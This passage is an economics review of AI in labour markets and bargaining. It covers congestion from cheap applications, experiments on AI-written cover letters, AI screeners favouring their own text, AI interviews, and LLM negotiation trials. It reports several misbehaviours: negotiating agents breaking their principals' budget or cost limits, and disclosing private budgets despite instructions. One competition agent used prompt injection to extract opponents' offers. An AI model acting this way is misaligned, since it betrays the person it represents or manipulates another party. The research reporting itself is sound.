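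The professors' side of the supposed dilemma is also doubtful. In the model, their payoff is the value of the papers they produce minus the wages they pay. If AI produces more papers per assistant, professors gain from using it even if every other professor does the same, so they have little reason to want joint restraint. They would have more reason if each paper were worth less when others published more, which is somewhat how publishing works. According to Card and DellaVigna, whom Wang cites, annual submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the number of published articles fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%, well before anyone wrote papers with AI.

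The number of good letters might not rise as much as it does in the example, either. Wang describes "effort laundering", in which an assistant uses AI to produce polished work with little thought, and expects professors to respond by setting tasks that show how an assistant reasons. A professor who wants future letters to be taken seriously has a reason to put in the effort to set such tasks. If enough professors do, good letters will remain hard to get.

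### Congestion

In both the Tullock contest and Wang's model, someone reads every application. Congestion begins when there are too many to read. Sending one more application takes the sender very little effort, but it uses reading time that would have gone to another. The sender has no reason to take this into account, because the harm falls on other applicants and the employer.

Suppose that 100 people are looking for work, and ten employers each have one job to fill and time to read 20 applications. A job is worth 1,000 to the person who gets it. For each jobseeker, two of the jobs look promising, each with a 10% chance of being a good fit, and the other eight are long shots, each with a 1% chance. An employer can find out whether a person fits only by reading their application.

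Suppose writing an application by hand takes time worth 10 to the applicant. People then apply only for the promising jobs. A long shot would be worth about 4 to them, since they would seldom suit the job and might face a rival who does. Each employer gets 20 applications, reads them all and has an 88% chance of finding someone suitable.

AI then reduces the cost of an application to 1, which makes long shots worth sending. A long shot sent to an employer who already has 20 applications will nearly always be read in place of one that was ten times as likely to be a good fit. Once every applicant applies to every employer, each employer has 100 applications and reads 20 at random.

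| | By hand | AI writes, people read | AI writes, AI reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Applications read per job | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Employers who find a suitable person | 88% | 43% | 95% |
| Average surplus per jobseeker | 68 | 33 | 85 |

When only applicants use AI, employers fill half as many jobs and the average jobseeker's surplus also halves, despite the time saved on writing. Jobseekers would be much better off, with a surplus of about 86 each, if they all used AI to write but applied only to their two promising jobs. But then any one of them could gain about 25 more by sending the other eight applications, so the restraint would not last without something like a fee or a cap. In the crowded market, a jobseeker who was the only one to give up the long shots would lose a little, and the benefit would go mainly to other people.

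The last column assumes that the employer's AI reads as accurately as a person and costs nothing. Under those assumptions, using AI to read AI-written applications benefits both sides, and the outcome is better than before anyone had AI. Adding AI on the receiving side is still defensive escalation, but here it undoes the harm that the senders caused. The benefit depends heavily on accuracy. Software that could only pick out the 20 promising applications would bring employers back to 88%, and software that sorted no better than chance would leave them at 43%.

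### Falling back on experience

Employers with limited reading time also have to decide which applicants to look at closely. *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, 2026) models a firm that makes this choice from an applicant's work experience and an application that AI has made less reliable. A Chinese-language article on the news site Huxiu, *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026), describes the model in detail.

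The firm has one vacancy. It can observe each applicant's experience but must pay for a full evaluation to learn whether the person suits the job, and it cannot hire anyone without one. Before paying, it estimates each applicant's suitability as

κ × (what the application suggests) + (1 − κ) × (the average for people with that experience).

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as applications become noisier. People with experience suit the job better on average, though many newcomers suit it too.

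The example below uses invented figures. The average suitability is 1 for experienced applicants and −1 for newcomers, and anyone at 0 or above suits the job. The last two columns show the average score the firm would give each applicant.

| Applicant | True suitability | Score when κ = 0.8 | Score when κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, suited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newcomer, suited | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
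| Experienced, unsuited | −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Newcomer, unsuited | −1 | −1 | −1 |

As applications become less informative, the firm starts to rank the unsuited veteran above the suited newcomer. The firm need not be biased against newcomers, since relying on group averages is the best it can do with poor information about individuals. In the full model, suited newcomers lose the most ground, but suited applicants with experience also lose some because they are better on average than experienced applicants as a whole.

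The firm also evaluates too few people, because it bears the whole cost of an evaluation but shares the benefit of a match. Suppose an evaluation costs 20 and a good match is worth 100 to the firm and 100 to the person hired. The firm will evaluate only applicants with at least a 20% chance of being suited (20/100), but counting both parties' benefits, anyone with at least a 10% chance is worth evaluating (20/200). If 15% of newcomers are suited and applications no longer carry any information about which ones, every newcomer has a 15% chance as far as the firm can tell. The firm then evaluates none of them, even if it has already rejected every experienced applicant.

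Experienced applicants can lose out as well. Suppose 40% of them are suited to the job and the cost of an evaluation rises to 45. The firm will now evaluate only applicants with at least a 45% chance of being suited, so it evaluates nobody and leaves the job empty, although evaluating anyone above 22.5% would be worth the cost to the firm and applicant combined. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that, under specific conditions on these thresholds, such failures become almost certain as applications approach pure noise. This is a theoretical limit, not an estimate of how often real firms behave this way.

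The model assumes that AI makes evaluation more expensive. If AI interviews reduced the cost from 20 to 10, the firm's threshold would fall to 10%, and it would evaluate newcomers even if their applications were worthless. The model also assumes the loss of information, whereas Qian and Yu derive it from applicants' responses to the hiring rule.

Ashlagi and colleagues propose a cheap intermediate assessment, such as a work sample, an on-site skills test or a structured first interview. Applicants who do well go on to the full evaluation. Having this option cannot hurt the firm, because it can ignore it. Suppose 80% of suited newcomers pass the test and 20% of unsuited ones do. A newcomer who passes then has a 41% chance of being suited, up from 15% and well above the firm's 20% threshold. Evaluating a newcomer without the test would lose the firm 5 on average, but with the test it gains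 6.2 before paying for the test. The firm therefore benefits from considering newcomers if the test costs less than 6.2 per person, though one in five suited newcomers will fail it.

This calculation leaves out the applicants' own time. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, 75% of applicants dropped out when applying required a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. The study also cites an experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which a similar requirement reduced completed applications by about 53% and deterred women and the most qualified applicants most.

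The test still works if applicants drop out at random, but it can fail if the best ones leave. At a cost of 3 per person, the test in the example is no longer worth running once fewer than about 10% of the newcomers who take it are suited. A firm that tests only a shortlist would lose fewer people, but it would still have to choose the shortlist, which unreliable applications make hard.

### The case for lower transaction costs

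All these models hold the number of jobs or places fixed, so they leave out the main argument for AI agents. Shahidi and colleagues start from transaction costs, the expense of using a market, which includes finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other party keeps to them. Much of this expense comes from the human time these tasks take. If AI agents do the work for almost nothing, people can make deals that were not worth the trouble before.

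In the earlier bicycle sale, the buyer and seller had a surplus of £40 to share. If finding each other and haggling takes £25 worth of time each, they would spend £50 to get £40, so they don't trade. If AI agents do it for £5 each, they trade and have £30 left between them. The prize in the contest has grown from nothing, so both people can gain even if their agents haggle harder than they would have.

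Shahidi and colleagues expect similar gains in work that people now put off. For a household repair, an AI agent could diagnose the fault, find the parts, choose a tradesperson and arrange the visit. It could also compare far more products than a person has time for. Sellers would then have more reason to improve what they sell and less reason to rely on marketing.

The internet's history gives some reason for caution. Many economists expected it to eliminate price differences between sellers of the same product by making search easier, but it largely failed to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time also became more valuable, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. AI agents don't have this problem, so they might reduce price differences more. But Shahidi and colleagues also expect firms to respond by making prices harder to compare, and AI agents may match buyers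 so closely to particular products that sellers can charge more.

AI agents might also make it practical to match people in better ways. One is deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley described in 1962. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and this continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. In the final matching, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they have, and applicants have no reason to misstate their preferences.

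Few markets use deferred acceptance, partly because ranking hundreds of options is too much work. AI agents could do that ranking for their principals, but employers would still have to rank applicants. To do so, they would need reliable information about individuals, which Ashlagi and colleagues expect to be scarce.

Shahidi and colleagues accept that AI agents can make a market worse even when everyone has good reason to use them, and give congestion in hiring as an example. In a September 2025 draft they went further and wrote that easier applications had already caused "excessive congestion in the labor market". Whether reducing effort helps seems to depend on what that effort was preventing. In the bicycle example it prevented a worthwhile deal, but the effort of writing a letter by hand mostly deterred applications that were unlikely to succeed.

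Wiles and Horton tested this from the employers' side in a large field experiment on an online labour market, reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*. They offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they made no more matches than employers who weren't offered a draft. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-assisted posts were more generic and less informative. Jobseekers therefore found it harder to tell which employers meant to hire, and they wasted time applying to ones that did not.

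## Experiments on AI-written applications and AI evaluators

In theory, employers learn less from AI-written applications than from those written without AI, unless AI helps strong applicants sufficiently more than weak ones. Researchers have tested this by comparing applications written with and without AI, and have also begun to test the AI that employers use to judge applications.

### Telling experts from non-experts

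Cowgill and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the hiring version, the applicants had worked in data science or management consulting, but not both. Each wrote a cover letter for a job in each field without help, and could then rewrite both letters using ChatGPT. In a parallel version, entrepreneurs pitched business ideas in retail and education to investors. Half of the pitches therefore came from people with experience in the field.

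In all, 343 people wrote pitches, and 801 evaluators with hiring or investing experience usually judged eight each. For each pitch, the evaluators estimated the chance that its writer had worked in the field. They knew which pitches involved ChatGPT.

ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike. Evaluators' ratings rose by about 4%, and the variance of those ratings fell by about 9%. The evaluators allowed for the extra polish, since their average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert stayed at 45%. But they found it harder to tell which writers were experts. Their uncertainty rose by about 4% and their errors by up to 9%. The paper's headline figure of 4–9% combines these two results.

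ChatGPT mainly made evaluators' estimates less confident. The share that were both confident and correct, meaning that they fell in the band nearest the truth, dropped from 22% to 19%, and confident mistakes also became slightly rarer. Estimates on the wrong side of 50% rose only from 36.1% to 36.8% of the total, so the 4–9% figure isn't an increase in the number of people misjudged. The 9% comes from a logarithmic measure, which gives great weight to the loss of very accurate estimates. The average squared error hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant.

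The evaluators were also poor judges of expertise. They rated 36% of experts as more than 60% likely to be experts, but also 32% of non-experts. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have had a lower average squared error, even on the pitches written without ChatGPT. The experiment therefore shows a small loss of information from pitches that were not very informative to begin with.

The average also combines two opposite results. ChatGPT raised errors by roughly 17% on the logarithmic measure when the writers came from English-speaking countries, and lowered them by about as much when the writers came from countries such as Poland, Mexico and South Korea. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that specialists with weak English still know their trade's vocabulary and can use it to guide ChatGPT, while non-specialists with weak English cannot. The evaluators' uncertainty did not differ significantly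 between the two groups of writers, so the improvement for the second group is less certain than it would appear from the error figures alone.

Evaluators said they would pay about $39 for further checks on a writer who had used ChatGPT, compared with $37 for one who had not. In a follow-up survey about hiring, they most often wanted an interview as the further check. These answers suggest that employers might respond to less reliable letters by paying for more checks, such as interviews.

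Two features of the experiment's design limit how far its results apply to real hiring. Real employers seldom know who used ChatGPT. Everyone also wrote the unaided version first, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

### Better letters without more interviews

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues used real recruiters and entry-level jobs at four large firms: Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. In spring 2024, 137 job-seeking students at two Dutch universities had about an hour to write a cover letter to one of the firms. Only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two recruiters at each firm marked the letters without knowing about the two groups. The best letters won cash prizes, and recruiters could ask to be put in touch with strong applicants.

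Letters written with ChatGPT scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weakest letters gained the most. The improvement came mainly from the introductions and closings. Recruiters cared more about the section on the applicant's motivation, which did not improve significantly even though most of the students had asked ChatGPT to work on it. They also cared about clarity. ChatGPT cut the rate of spelling and grammar mistakes by 39%, but it used longer words and made the letters harder to read.

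The recruiters were not significantly more willing to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT did not change how applicants were matched to firms, but the sample is too small to show this. Recruiters gave 28% of the unaided letters a high chance of an interview. The margin of error around the estimate for ChatGPT users runs from about 14% to 48%, so ChatGPT could have substantially helped or hurt applicants without the experiment detecting it.

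In a second experiment, 401 recruiters on Prolific each judged five letters from a set of twelve. One group knew nothing about ChatGPT's role, a second knew that it had helped with some letters but not which ones, and a third knew which ones. The second group also had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT, and they were right 49% of the time, no better than tossing a coin.

Among the best third of letters, this uncertainty hurt the applicants who had written without ChatGPT. Recruiters who knew only that some letters involved ChatGPT were less inclined to interview these applicants than recruiters who knew nothing about its use. Recruiters who knew exactly which letters were unaided treated them at least as well as the recruiters who knew nothing did. The ChatGPT letters fared about the same in all three groups. Suspicion that recruiters could not check therefore seems to have hurt good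 writers who had worked unaided. The evidence is thin, because the top third contained only two letters of each kind and some of the differences were borderline significant.

About half of the recruiters favoured requiring applicants to disclose AI use. Such a rule would help unaided writers only if recruiters could believe the disclosures. Applicants who used ChatGPT could deny it, since recruiters cannot detect its use.

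An earlier trial, which Abbas Nejad and colleagues compare with their own, had a clearer result. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Wiles and colleagues gave randomly chosen jobseekers on an online freelancing platform a tool that suggested corrections to text they had already written. The tool improved their writing, and employers hired them more often.

Several differences could explain why this help raised hiring when ChatGPT did not detectably raise interest in interviewing applicants. The documents were résumés of about 70 words, mostly about work experience, so an applicant's motivation mattered less. Only a fifth of the jobseekers came from English-speaking countries. Without help, the jobseekers had an error rate of 8%, compared with 2.8% for the Dutch students, so there were more mistakes to correct. Employers in 2021 also had less reason to suspect that applicants who wrote well had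 used software.

The kind of help also matters. Correcting a sentence can make a person's experience easier to understand without adding any claims, which benefits both employer and applicant. This fits Cowgill and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT made screening more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries. In both cases, imperfect English may have hidden ability that better writing revealed.

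The trial still doesn't show that everyone would gain if everyone had the tool, because some of the extra jobs might otherwise have gone to jobseekers without it.

### When AI judges AI-written résumés

People judged the applications in all these experiments. As a side check, Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had ChatGPT mark the students' letters. It gave higher scores to the letters it had helped to write, although it was not told which they were. This is an example of self-preference, an AI evaluator's tendency to favour text written by the same model.

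Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured self-preference on a larger scale. They started with 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, all written by people before AI writing tools were common. For each résumé, they removed the opening summary and had AI models write a new one from the rest of the document. An AI evaluator then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, one it had written and one by either the original human writer or a different model.

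The study covered nine models: three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo), large models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, a smaller one from Mistral, and two very small Meta models, included to test whether size mattered. All the models had to keep their summaries to a normal length, because AI evaluators tend to favour longer answers. The two summaries being compared appeared in random order.

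The models might have preferred AI-written summaries simply because those summaries were better. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, sentence structure and closeness to the rest of the résumé. After that, the larger models still had a self-preference of between 67% and 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally good human one about 9%. The smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest had none.

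The second check used 18 human judges, who compared pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's LLaMA 3.3-70B favoured their own summaries even when the judges thought the human-written one was better. This is stronger evidence than the statistical adjustment, which can account only for qualities that software can measure. But each judge saw only 30 pairs, and the judges were Prolific participants who may not have been recruiters.

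Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting. In each round, an evaluator chose four résumés from a pool of ten, which contained a human-written and an AI-written version for each of five candidates. Depending on the occupation, the version written by the evaluator's own model was 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the car trade.

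### Choosing the screener's model

This kind of advantage gives applicants a reason to use the same model as the employer. The table uses an invented example in which 100 equally good applicants compete for 20 interviews, and the screener is one and a half times as likely to choose a résumé that was written by its own model as one that wasn't.

| Applicants using the screener's model | Chance of an interview for a user | Chance for a non-user |
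|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 50 | 24% | 16% |
| 99 | 20% | 13% |
| 100 | 20% | – |

An applicant who switches to the screener's model gains, however many others have already switched, and everyone else loses a little. Once all 100 have switched, each has the same 20% chance as at the start, but anyone who stopped using the model would lose about a third of that chance. If the model is free and saves time, this does little harm to those who use it, but it does lasting harm to people who can't or won't. Until everyone has switched, the employer also risks choosing applicants because of the model they used.

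It is much less clear how strongly this pushes applicants towards one particular model, because the results were mixed when the evaluators compared their own summaries with those of other AI models. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 had a self-preference of 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against LLaMA 3.3-70B. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own, and LLaMA had little preference either way. With the human judges' verdicts as the measure of quality, only LLaMA had a significant self-preference, of about 13% against GPT-4o.

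Much of an evaluator's preference for its own text over human text may therefore be a preference for AI writing in general. The experiment could not separate the two preferences, because no evaluator compared a human summary with one by a different AI model. For an applicant, using some AI model probably matters more than using the same model as the evaluator. Pagan and colleagues' experiment with cover letters suggests that the choice of model still matters somewhat, since it pushed some strong candidates behind weaker ones.

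Applicants also seldom know which model an employer uses. Their best guess is probably a popular one, so pressure to match the employer's model could lead most of them to the same few products. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which a dominant model's style becomes the standard for résumés and strengthens that model's advantage.

The researchers tested two remedies. The simpler was to instruct the evaluator to judge only the text's quality and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. This reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61%, LLaMA's from 79% to 30% and DeepSeek's from 72% to 60%. The second was to add the two very small Meta models to the panel and take a majority vote, which reduced all three figures to between 23% and 30%.

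The voting remedy may reduce self-preference partly by making the decision more random. Very small models may be poor judges of a résumé, and an evaluator that chose at random would have no self-preference at all. An employer would want to rule out this explanation before adopting the remedy. That would require an experiment that checks whether the panel chose better candidates, as well as whether it chose fewer of its own summaries.

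### AI interviews as a harder test

An employer can also rely on interviews instead of written applications, asking candidates questions that follow from their answers. AI makes such interviews cheap enough to offer to everyone. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested them with about 70,000 applicants. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Some applicants were interviewed by an AI voice agent, some by a human recruiter, and some could choose. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

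Applicants who had the AI interview were 12% more likely to receive an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports that the number who started work and the number who stayed for at least a month both rose by 18%. The additional recruits stayed at about the same rate as the others, which suggests that the recruiters found suitable people they would otherwise have missed, and that the AI interviews did not simply make everyone look better.

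According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of them. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice chose the AI. If the number of jobs was fixed, some of the extra offers would otherwise have gone to people interviewed by humans.

The applicants in that trial would have had an interview anyway, but in a trial at micro1, an online recruitment platform, the AI interview was an additional step. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Better Together*, describes the micro1 trial and a second, smaller experiment. Two of its four authors work at micro1, which makes the interviewing software.

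In the larger experiment, a junior software job attracted nearly 37,000 applications. After removing people who had applied more than once, the researchers randomly divided 34,493 applicants into two groups. In one, a recruiter chose finalists using résumés and an automated résumé score. In the other, applicants were first invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, and the recruiter also saw a report on those who completed it. A hiring manager then interviewed the 35 finalists from each group without knowing which group they came from.

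Of the 35 finalists chosen from résumés, 12 passed, compared with 19 of the 35 chosen with the AI interviews. Although thousands of people applied, the result depends on a difference of seven people. The difference is not statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it becomes significant after adjusting for the finalists' characteristics.

The smaller experiment gives better evidence about the interview itself. All 1,108 candidates in it had completed an AI interview, and only the recruiters' access to the reports varied. Recruiters who saw the reports chose finalists who passed 46% of the time, compared with 29% for recruiters who did not. The true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. Recruiters with the reports chose people with lower résumé scores but stronger skills in the AI interview, so the reports gave them information that the résumés had not.

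The interviews revealed that some applicants had exaggerated their skills. In the larger experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill for which the AI gave them the lowest possible rating. An independent software developer reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with the AI on 96% of the ratings. Where they disagreed, the developer gave the lower rating.

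Past records from the platform suggest that the reports are most useful for assessing people with little experience. Aka and colleagues used the reports to predict who would pass a final interview. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, a model using only conventional information ranked them correctly 62% of the time, and adding the AI report raised this to 79%. The improvement was smaller for more senior candidates, from 78% to 86%. Ashlagi and colleagues expect newcomers to lose most when applications become unreliable, so a test that is most useful for assessing newcomers is a promising remedy.

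Most of this information required applicants' time. In the larger experiment, about 6,400 people completed the interview, spending between 3,200 and 4,300 hours in total. If the difference of seven successful finalists is real, each additional one took roughly 500 hours of applicants' time. The three-quarters of applicants who dropped out effectively lost their chance of the job.

### AI help during the interview

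An AI interview is a harder test than a letter only if applicants answer for themselves. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), which draws on interviews with applicants and comments from Reddit, found 167 comments about how to get through AI interviews. One commenter proposed to "just let AI talk to AI", and 26 Reddit users described relying on outside help, sometimes including answers written by AI.

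People who discuss such tactics online are not typical of all applicants, so the comments show that this happens but not how often. They also suggest a motive, as one interviewee described it as "surviving a system that already feels stacked against you". This is defensive escalation, prompted by a test that employers adopted because letters had become easy to produce.

The trials suggest that such help had not yet made interviews worthless. Aka and colleagues' finalists still had to convince a human interviewer, and those chosen with AI reports tended to do better. The software also scored each candidate for signs of cheating, and recruiters could see the score. But an applicant who can get good answers from an AI model during an interview no longer needs the skill that the interview is meant to test. If enough people did this, AI interviews would become less informative for the same reason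 that letters did, and they would still take each applicant half an hour.

### AI on both sides, and newer models

Of these studies, only Xu and colleagues' used AI on both sides throughout, and it involved no real applicants or jobs. Abbas Nejad and colleagues used AI on both sides only in their side check, and Cowgill and colleagues used human evaluators. In the two interview trials, AI questioned the applicants and people made the decisions. Many of those applicants had probably used AI on their résumés, but neither trial varied whether they did. None of the experiments let applicants and employers respond to each other over several rounds, so they measure only single steps in an escalation.

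The models are also old. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the four researchers behind the Dutch experiments, argues in SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) that results from GPT-3.5 probably understate AI's effects. That is plausible for the narrowing gap between strong and weak letters, and recruiters are unlikely to have become better at spotting AI as its writing has improved. The finding that ChatGPT did not win applicants more interviews is less likely to hold, because GPT-3.5 failed to improve the section on motivation and a late-2026 model that questions an applicant at length before writing might well improve it.

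Newer models could also change who benefits. In 2023, specialists with weak English seem to have gained more from ChatGPT because they knew enough to guide and correct it. A model that needs less guidance may help non-specialists just as much, and the improvement in screening would then disappear. The larger models that Xu and colleagues tested showed stronger self-preference, which gives no reason to expect that more capable models will be free of it. Employers can measure this bias in a new model fairly easily by repeating the comparison with their own old résumés. It is harder to check whether an AI interview still works, because that depends on the applicants' AI as well as the employer's.

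## Experiments on AI agents bargaining one against one

Bargaining experiments often have AI on both sides, whereas most of the hiring experiments had it on only one. Researchers record each side's result in money or points, so they can add the two.

### Dividing surplus and losing it

Suppose a tenant would pay up to £1,100 a month for a flat and the landlord would accept as little as £900, which gives them a surplus of £200 a month to share. As in the bicycle sale, the price only determines how they divide the surplus, but if the deal fails, neither gets any of it.

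A garage worth £70 a month to the tenant and £30 to the landlord would raise the total to £240 if the lease included it, but a pair that argues only about the rent will miss the extra £40. Negotiation researchers call haggling over a price "distributive" and bargaining with room for such trades "integrative".

A deal can also destroy surplus. If the flat is worth only £800 to the tenant and the tenant's AI agent signs at £950, the landlord gains £50, the tenant loses £150, and together they are £100 worse off than with no deal. Prices alone therefore show only which side gained from the other. To find combined losses, researchers have to count failed deals, missed trades and deals that someone should have refused.

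### Strong and weak models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. They collected the retail prices of 100 products and had GPT-4o estimate the seller's cost for each. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. The agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, and GPT-4o judged whether the buyer had accepted.

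Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles against one another and against themselves, bargaining over 50 of the products at five budgets each. To measure the financial cost of having a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases in which every pairing in the table reached a deal.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
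|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

A weak agent costs a seller much more than it costs a buyer. The 14% is a fall in the price the seller receives, so the percentage loss of profit is larger, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the 14% as lost profit. If a product retails at $100 and costs the seller $75, a sale at the strong agents' discount brings a profit of about $19, and a sale at 14% below that price brings about $6. The average payment was over $1 million, however, so the percentages in the last column mainly reflect houses.

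All 39 cases ended in a deal, so whatever one side lost, the other gained. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across all the buyers' models, so a GPT-3.5 buyer would probably also have got a discount near 17%. This estimate is rough, because the 2.6 points come from a wider set of deals than the 39. When both sides use DeepSeek-R1, the discount is 6%, so buyers probably pay more than they did before anyone upgraded. Yet no buyer would want to go back alone, because that would cost another 2%. If the estimate holds, escalation here moves money from buyers to sellers without making both worse off.

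Agents that get good prices can still lose profit by closing fewer deals. OpenAI's o3 was the best at holding prices up as a seller and pushing them down as a buyer, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but also closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 combined good margins with frequent sales and earned 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. A failed deal is sometimes the right result, because a seller should turn away a buyer who cannot cover its costs. But o3 also failed to sell to some buyers who could afford more than the retail price, and some of those sales would presumably have benefited both sides.

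### Deals that an agent should have refused

Some agents broke the limits their principals had set. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the nine models whose size Zhu and colleagues report, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 8% as a seller. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 1.7% of cases as a buyer and 0.5% as a seller. Better bargainers did not always stay within their limits more often, since o3 went over budget in 2.7% of cases and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini in only 0.4%.

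Stanford HAI describes a case in which a buyer had $500 to spend on an iPhone that retailed at about $1,000, and the buyer's agent paid $900 for it. Whether the sale destroyed surplus depends on what the $500 represented. If the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer and cost the seller $700, the two together lost $200. If the buyer valued it at $1,000 but had only $500 in the bank, the sale created surplus but left the buyer in debt.

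Several models also paid more than the retail price when they had a generous budget. Often the seller's agent asked about the budget early, and the buyer's agent disclosed it despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary. The seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure. Other buyers' agents, mostly weak ones with low budgets, kept asking for a discount after the seller's agent named its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

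Agents with less to spend also got larger discounts, with averages differing by nearly 9 percentage points between some budgets. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with money to spare stop bargaining early. But part of the gap is probably automatic, because a buyer with a budget far below the retail price needs a large discount to complete a purchase without exceeding its budget.

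All nine models are now old, but gaps between models need not shrink as models improve, because results depend on how one side's model compares with the other's. Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen2.5 got better prices than smaller ones, as both buyers and sellers. *AgenticPay*, a test of bargaining in natural language that also measures total welfare, showed substantial gaps among leading models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* compared agents using Claude Opus 4.5 with agents using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in a market with real participants.

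### Which bargaining styles pay

A principal can also change an agent's instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted agents to haggle over a table, an exercise the entrants had not seen before. After getting the results, they had five days to revise their instructions for the final round, which covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each kind of negotiation. The agents completed 180,098 negotiations in all.

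GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and separately for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs), so an agent could score high on both.

Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. When Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the rental and employment negotiations, and they no longer created significantly more value. Warmth seems to have preserved value by preventing failed deals, but not to have helped agents find better trades.

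Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they talked for longer and failed to agree more often. Even counting the failures, dominance still helped on average in haggling over price, but it brought no significant overall benefit when the negotiation covered several issues.

Nobody assigned these styles at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones, so warmth may not have caused all of the difference. Each negotiation was also a one-time encounter, so the agents had no reputation to protect.

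Two of the most successful agents used techniques specific to AI. One, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, inserting text that the other side's model treated as an instruction, to make opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. When an opponent then proposed something worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that, a line from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% of all agents for opponents' satisfaction.

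The other agent prepared as thoroughly as negotiation theorists have long advised people to, using step-by-step reasoning hidden from its opponents. It listed its goals, ranked the issues, set a walk-away point and estimated what the other side wanted. It earned the most points in the rental and employment negotiations and ranked in about the top 1% for value created. Its opponents also gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the competition. AI agents supplied those ratings, but they correlated moderately well with people's ratings in a separate check.

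### If everyone copies the winners

The competition shows how each style fared against the agents people submitted, not how it would fare against copies of itself. Suppose two agents have 100 to divide. Two warm agents always agree and split it equally. A dominant agent gets 70 when it reaches a deal with a warm one, which happens 90% of the time. Two dominant agents also split the 100 equally, but they agree only 70% of the time. The table shows the average results from these invented figures, with the row agent's result first.

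| | Other agent warm | Other agent dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50, 50 | 27, 63 |
| Dominant | 63, 27 | 35, 35 |

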